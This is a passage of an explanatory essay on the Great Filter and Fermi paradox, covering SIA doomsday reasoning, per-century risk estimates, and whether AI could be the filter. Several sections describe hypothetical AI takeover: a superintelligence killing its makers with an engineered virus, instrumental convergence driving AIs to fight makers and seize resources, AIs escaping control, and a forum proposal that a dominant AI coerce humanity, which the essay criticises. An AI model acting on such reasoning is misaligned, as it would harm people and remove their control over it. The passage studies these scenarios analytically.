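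Suppose the past steps, taken together, are equally likely to be easy or nearly impossible, and the same is true, independently, of the future step. The silence rules out the case where both are easy. Three equally likely cases remain, and the future step is easy in one of them, so our chance of an easy future is a third. If we then discover that the past steps were easy, that chance drops to zero.

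Bostrom's argument depends on treating the past and future steps as independent. Vilhelm Verendel and Olle Häggström tested it with different priors for those steps. Under two priors with independent steps, discovering alien life lowered the expected chance that humanity will expand. Under a third, which made the chance of getting to our stage always equal to the chance of getting beyond it, the discovery raised the expected chance of expansion, because evidence that getting to our stage is easier than we thought was also evidence that getting beyond it is easier.

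Full correlation is hard to believe, since the chemistry of early oceans has no obvious connection with the politics of dangerous technology. Some hazards could affect both chances, such as the gamma-ray bursts that Wilman and colleagues discuss, which could cause mass extinctions before or after life reaches our stage. Even with full correlation, the discovery would be only slightly good news. If the two chances are equal and their product can't exceed one in 10 billion, neither can exceed one in 100,000. The discovery would raise our prospects toward that ceiling, but anyone who held this prior already believed that humanity would almost certainly fail to expand.

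Finding a civilization like ours would be a worse sign for our future than finding microbes. *Grabby Aliens*, a summary of a later model by Hanson and colleagues, compares the number of "quiet" civilizations with the number that expand. In the model, the ratio of quiet to expanding civilizations must exceed 10,000 to one for even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. It must exceed 10 million to one for any to be active here now, if quiet civilizations last a million years. We are quiet so far, so a higher ratio means a lower chance that we will expand.

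### The argument from our own existence

So far our existence has counted only as proof that a civilization can reach our stage, but some philosophers infer more from it. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, applied this assumption to the Great Filter and concluded that the filter is probably ahead of us.

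Two hypotheses about 10 billion planets could explain the silence equally well. With an early filter, one planet in 10 billion reaches our stage, and its civilization then certainly expands. With a late filter, one planet in 100 reaches our stage, but only one in 100 million of those civilizations expands. Both hypotheses predict one expanding civilization on average, but the late filter predicts 100 million civilizations at our stage, while the early filter predicts one. SIA therefore multiplies the odds of the late filter by 100 million. Someone who initially thought a late filter a million times less likely than an early one would end up thinking it 100 times more likely.

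Hanson accepted the argument at the time and wrote in *Very Bad News* that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential). Grace also tried two rival principles for reasoning about one's own existence. According to an abstract reproduced in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), one of them reliably raised the estimated risk of extinction too, while the other, the self-sampling assumption, gave different results for some parameters.

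An early reply, *SIA won't doom you*, objected that filter arguments depend on when we appeared in cosmic history, which Grace's model left out. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, included the timing and still got a pessimistic result. They let q be the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand between galaxies. If the rate at which such civilizations arise is uncertain enough, under SIA we divide the prior probability of each value of q by q, because a universe with a low q can contain many civilizations like ours without filling up before we appear. If we started out thinking q was equally likely to be 50 percent or 0.5 percent, we should end up 99 percent sure of the lower value.

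Olson and Ord considered whether q could be low for a harmless reason, with civilizations surviving but choosing to stay at home. They split q into independent challenges that every civilization must meet, such as surviving and then deciding to expand, and found that SIA makes us more pessimistic about all of them. A search that finds no expanding civilizations doesn't change this result. Only starting to expand ourselves would reverse it, and by then it would be too late to serve as a warning.

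The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the lowest value allowed for q, which is an arbitrary choice, and very little on the evidence. Suppose q could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to 1, with each factor of ten equally likely. The silence then lowers the average chance of expanding from 11 percent to 0.09 percent. If the range extends down to one in a million, the average falls from 7 percent to 0.0014 percent.

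Two forum models simulate civilizations spreading across the universe, and both set such a floor in advance. In one, the floor is one in 10,000. SIA then makes expanding civilizations common enough to take most of the space we could ever reach. How the filter divides between past and future hardly affects this result, because a higher chance of expanding goes with rarer life. In the other model, the floor is one in 100, and in the world that best fits our observations, about 2.5 percent of civilizations like ours expand. Distance then also helps explain the silence, because other expanding civilizations exist but are so far away that we would typically have to wait 1.5 billion years to see one. A 2.5 percent chance is still bleak, but it is far higher than the one in 100 million in the example above.

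SIA is contentious because it implies, without any experiment, that the physical theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Xu takes the rule further in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* and finds that it no longer favors a late filter. A civilization that spread between galaxies could run vast numbers of computer simulations of people in our position. These simulated people would outnumber the inhabitants of any universe full of doomed planets, so SIA would favor the hypothesis that we live in a simulation run by a civilization that survived. The doomsday conclusion therefore depends on which observers one counts.

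Olson and Ord offer a way to test their argument for extra existential risk. By the same reasoning, they divide the prior for the maximum speed of expansion by the cube of that speed, which predicts that fast interstellar probes will be surprisingly impractical. If such probes prove easy to build, the argument for extra risk loses its credibility too.

### From lifetimes to risk per century

We can compare these arguments with ordinary estimates of existential risk by converting an average lifetime into a risk per century. If L measures how long a civilization survives and the risk is constant, the chance of ending within a century is 1 − e^(−100/L), or 39 percent for an L of 200 years. Dividing 100 by 200 overstates the risk, at 50 percent, because a civilization can end only once.

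| Average lifetime | Where the figure comes from | Risk per century | Inferred from the silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | the short-lived majority in the example above | 39% | no |
| 550 years | Ord's one in six, if it never changed | 17% | no |
| 1,000 years | Sotos's example | 10% | no |
| 5,000 years | Rahvar and Rouhani's limit | 2% | yes |
| 10,000 years | Drake's choice in 1961 | 1% | no |

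In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, a figure Wilman and colleagues still quote in their 2026 review. Ord reached it by judging individual hazards, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI, rather than by reasoning from the silence. Two years earlier, he, Sandberg and Drexler had found the silence to be very weak evidence about our extinction.

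Ord's figure is about eight times the 2 percent that follows from the strictest published limit on L. The limit therefore shouldn't make anyone who shares his view of the coming century more worried about it. The limit would matter more for later centuries, because it would count against the hope that the danger will soon pass for good.

SIA could change the estimate much more, depending on the kind of uncertainty behind the one-in-six estimate. If every civilization faces the same known one-in-six risk, q has only one possible value and there is nothing to update. But suppose we are five-sixths confident that practically all civilizations survive and expand, and one-sixth confident that only one in a thousand does. The overall risk is still one in six, but Olson and Ord's rule would raise it above 99 percent.

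Even if there is a strong late filter, we don't know when the danger will come. Hanson allows up to a million years for our descendants to begin expanding. If the risk is constant and only one civilization in a million survives that long, the risk is 0.14 percent per century. If expansion can begin within 1,000 years, the same survival rate implies a risk of 75 percent per century.

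## Whether artificial intelligence could be the cause

A late filter must be something that almost every civilization encounters and almost none survives. Bostrom thought the most likely candidate was a technology, and several writers have since proposed artificial intelligence. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Garrett (2024) argues that AI usually ends a civilization's detectable life within 200 years.

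### Where the 200 years come from

Garrett assumes that other civilizations arise in the galaxy and that all of them develop AI early in their technological history. He sees two dangers. Rival groups would build AI into their weapons, which could escalate a conflict into nuclear war by making decisions faster than anyone can check them. Later, a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds its makers' ability at nearly all tasks) might regard its makers as a drain on energy and space and kill them, for example with an engineered virus.

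A civilization spread over several planets could lose one and learn from the loss. But Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, because AI research needs mainly data and computing power. Building a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries, because it requires overcoming limits of energy, materials and biology. If technology develops in this order everywhere, nearly all civilizations face the danger of superintelligence while they are still on one planet. Garrett therefore puts L at 100 to 200 years.

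He then turns to the Drake equation. R*, fp and ne multiply to about 0.1, and he adopts an optimistic 0.1 for the product of fl, fi and fc. This gives

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L,

so N is 1 or 2. With so few civilizations in the galaxy, Garrett would expect current radio searches to find nothing, since their telescopes see only a tiny part of the sky at a time.

Garrett bases this value of L on a judgment about how fast two technologies develop, not on the silence, and then checks that it doesn't contradict the searches. Much longer lifetimes pass the same check. With his factors, an L of 100,000 years gives 1,000 civilizations, and Crawford thinks present searches could plausibly miss that many. Garrett also notes that biologists suggest far lower values for the last three factors, which would allow even longer lifetimes.

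Garrett's optimistic factors give one new civilization a century, or 100 million over 10 billion years, and AI would have to stop practically all of them to be the filter. Garrett considers it probable that every technical civilization will badly misjudge the effects of AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a reply on the space blog Centauri Dreams, objects that this "probable" is heavily shaped by our own outlook.

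Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, argues for AI by ruling out other threats. Bailey considers natural disasters too rare, climate change slow enough for a civilization to respond, and nuclear weapons hard to make and relatively easy to control, whereas AI is spreading quickly and nobody fully understands it. Bailey adds the "second species" argument, that a planet may have room for only one most intelligent species, as the fate of the Neanderthals suggests. Bailey rejects the strongest rival explanation, that life is rare, on the grounds that Earth should be a typical planet. But observers will always find themselves on a planet where life arose, however few such planets there are.

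Bailey also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same things, such as survival, power and resources, to achieve them. This explains why an AI might fight its makers, and it also gives the AI a reason to leave its home planet after winning.

### An AI that outlives its makers

In 1998 Hanson expected that interstellar colonists could be self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram. He later remarked in passing that the disaster behind the silence can't be a hostile superintelligence, "because that should be visible". The essay *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) develops this remark, arguing that an AI that wipes out its makers and then spreads between the stars is itself the kind of lasting, expanding civilization that the Great Filter is supposed to prevent.

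Grace further argued in *sia says ai is no big threat* that if an AI from Earth is going to take over the reachable universe, we are about to get through the whole filter, which apparently nobody else in our part of the universe has done. All of the filter must then lie behind us, which SIA counts heavily against because only one civilization would have reached our stage.

*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a very short forum post from 2014, argues that a civilization with AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must act before a civilization builds AI. If AI is easy to build, we are close to building it and the filter is behind us. The alternative, that AI is hard, looks less plausible now than it did in 2014.

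Whether AI can explain the silence depends on what happens to the machines. A war fought with AI might destroy them along with their makers. The machines might instead survive but do nothing detectable from a distance, or they might survive and expand. If civilizations are common, expanding machines should have become visible or reached Earth long ago, so only the first two outcomes fit what we see.

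Garrett's first danger, war, could explain the silence. His second, a superintelligence that eliminates its makers, could explain it only if the superintelligence then stays quiet. Garrett writes that machines would be especially well suited to space travel, and he treats the absence of any galaxy-spanning civilization as more evidence for a filter. Centauri Dreams replies that a window of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilizations, but the machines that supersede them should show up in our searches.

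Garrett's case therefore rests mainly on war, which would have to come in the narrow period after AI controls weapons but before machines can maintain themselves without their makers. The war would also have to leave nobody able to rebuild. One reader of the 2014 post suggested such a filter, which destroys civilizations when they are about to develop AI. Another answered that civilizations would develop technologies in different orders, so some should get past AI before they invent whatever would have destroyed them. That seems a safe assumption if there are 100 million civilizations.

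### Machines that stay quiet

If the machines survive quietly, something must keep them from spreading. Another reader of the 2014 post proposed that most AIs that escape control have purely local goals, because they begin as prototypes or weapons designed for limited tasks. A critic responded that more energy helps with almost any goal, so even these AIs would expand. But energy from other stars would arrive far too late for most local tasks, and an AI that needed more energy would use its own star first. Local goals could plausibly keep some AIs from spreading, but it is much less plausible that they would stop every AI.

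The astronomer Sergey Popov suggested in 2026 that civilizations will hand their major decisions to AI, which will see no point in expansion for prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, agrees about prestige but thinks a rational AI would still want backups. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much as a large power station generates in half a day. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to every star system within 100 light-years.

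Ivliev's condition for launching them is

pV > c,

where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization without backups, V is the value it places on its long-term survival, and c is the cost. This assumes that backups remove the whole risk, and an AI that cares nothing for the distant future has a V of zero. But c is so small that almost any concern for survival satisfies the condition, and Ivliev needs only a few civilizations to have that concern. He answers the worry that self-replicating probes could spread out of control by proposing strict limits on their replication. A single such civilization could seed a large region of the galaxy over millions of years.

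Ivliev expects these probes to be small, dormant most of the time and almost impossible to see from another star. This would explain why astronomers see no galaxy-wide engineering, but the probes should still have reached the solar system. Even at 1 percent of light speed, they could cross the galaxy in 10 million years. Ivliev accepts this and concludes that no old civilization within reach of us ever developed automated industry in space. AI that expands quietly therefore doesn't explain the silence, because Ivliev still has to assume a filter that stops civilizations before they build such industry. The failure to find probes so far is also weak evidence that none are here, because hardly anyone has searched the Moon, the asteroids or stable orbits for them.

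De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, proposes that machines are widespread but have no interest in us. In this model, AIs arise less often than biological civilizations, which must first build them, but they last longer, with a median lifetime of 1 million years compared with 1,000 years for their makers. The two effects nearly cancel out, giving a median N of 0.46 for biological civilizations and 0.68 for AIs. If the median AI lasts 100 million years, the median number of AIs in the galaxy rises to 103. These results depend on assumed lifetimes, as Garrett's do, but they show that AI could lengthen L instead of shortening it.

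De Visscher attributes the silence to efficiency, because machines that waste nothing would spread thinly and leak no signals. A single wasteful AI would undermine this explanation. De Visscher answers that AIs would merge when they met, leaving no rogues, but a rogue could still exist if the others had not yet met it.

Fear is another possible motive. The economist Naudé (2023) uses game theory in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* to argue that a civilization should hide, because any stranger who discovers it may strike first. He also argues that an AI would want to colonize the galaxy before its rivals did, so the same fear gives it a reason to expand as well as to hide.

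The forum post *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* tries to explain why every civilization would stay small. It argues that large-scale space industry needs enormous computing power, which would produce highly capable AI before the industry could be built. Biological populations would never all agree to stay small, but a dominant AI could stop them from expanding by killing, persuading or, most plausibly, coercing them. The post therefore calls this a "large-footprint filter", which civilizations can survive but only by losing their freedom to expand.

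Domination could explain why everyone within one civilization obeys the same rule, but not why AIs that arose separately on millions of planets would all choose that rule. A commenter also pointed out that we see no large AI civilizations either. The post suggests that AI safety researchers should aim for a humane form of coercion. That is a drastic recommendation to base on cosmic silence, especially since it depends on dismissing the possibility that we are the first civilization in our region.

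### Machines too fast to see coming

A different reply accepts that the machines expand, but holds that they move too fast for anyone to see them coming. It appeared in the comments on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the forum version of the 2015 essay. If a front sets out from D light-years away at speed v, its first light takes D years to reach us and the front itself takes D × c/v years, where c is now the speed of light. The warning time is the difference:

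D × (c/v − 1) years.

| Speed of the front | Warning from 100,000 light-years | Warning from 1 billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of light speed | 100 years | 1 million years |
| 99% | 1,010 years | 10 million years |
| 50% | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 10% | 900,000 years | 9 billion years |

The last column ignores the expansion of the universe. A front moving at 99 percent of light speed would be visible from the far side of the galaxy only during the last 1,010 years before the machines arrived, and very few civilizations would have telescopes in that period. The commenter who proposed a probe traveling at 99.9 percent of light speed admitted that nobody knows how to slow one down at its destination.

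Within one galaxy, though, speed makes little difference. Even the 100,000 years of warning at half the speed of light is only a hundred-thousandth of 10 billion years, so hardly anyone would see a slow front coming either. Another commenter pointed out that we need to explain why no front has already arrived, and added that if expanding civilizations were common, nearly all civilizations that still saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier in cosmic history.

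This rebuttal is strong at Garrett's birth rate of one new civilization a century. Machines traveling at 99 percent of light speed would cross the galaxy in about 101,000 years, so at most about 1,000 more civilizations could appear before the first one's machines had spread everywhere. Without the machines, 100 million would have arisen. Those 1,000 would all have appeared soon after the first, but Earth is well over a billion years younger than the average rocky planet, so our existence here would be surprising if such machines were common.

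The reply works better for other galaxies, where the warning time at half the speed of light can reach a billion years and fast machines would be harder to notice. But the reply doesn't make AI a filter because, as its proponent acknowledged, every civilization could survive the arrival of AI and we would still see nothing.

### A dangerous AI in an empty galaxy

None of this shows that AI is safe. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* describes a universe where a planet has a one-in-10^100 chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one-in-10 chance of surviving the development of superintelligence. The sky would be empty, and we would still face a 90 percent risk of not surviving that development. If intelligent life is so rare that nobody else has built such an AI, we would see the same silence whether the technology is harmless or almost always fatal, so we can't infer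 the danger from the silence.

Grace's argument, too, applies to both safe and dangerous AI. It makes any AI that spreads across the universe less likely, whether the AI serves its makers or has killed them. Someone who accepts the argument should lower the probability that such an AI will come from Earth, but has no reason to change the probability that it would be hostile if it did.

The objection does imply that the more probable a late filter is, the less probable a hostile AI that expands must be, because civilizations that the filter stops can't have produced expanding machines. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, uses Bayesian models to study this conflict, in which at most one of the two dangers is real but we may find evidence for both. He concludes that convincing evidence for both could be better news than convincing evidence for only one.

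A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a late filter awaits us, a 20 percent chance that a hostile AI does, and a 60 percent chance that neither does. If our judgment is sound, we find evidence only for a danger that is real. If it is alarmist, we find evidence for both dangers, whether or not either is real. So if we find evidence for just one, our judgment must be sound and that danger is certain. If we find evidence for both, our judgment must be alarmist, so we have learned nothing about either danger and the total risk is still 40 percent.

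The good news depends on both warnings coming from the same faulty source. Suppose instead that two independent investigations each look for one of the dangers, and that each is nine times as likely to report its danger if the danger is real as if it is not. The first report of danger raises the total risk from 40 to 77 percent, and a report of the other danger raises it to 86 percent. Miller's conflict also arises only if the hostile AI would go on to expand. A war that destroyed the machines as well as humanity would be both an AI catastrophe and a late filter, so evidence for either could be evidence for both.
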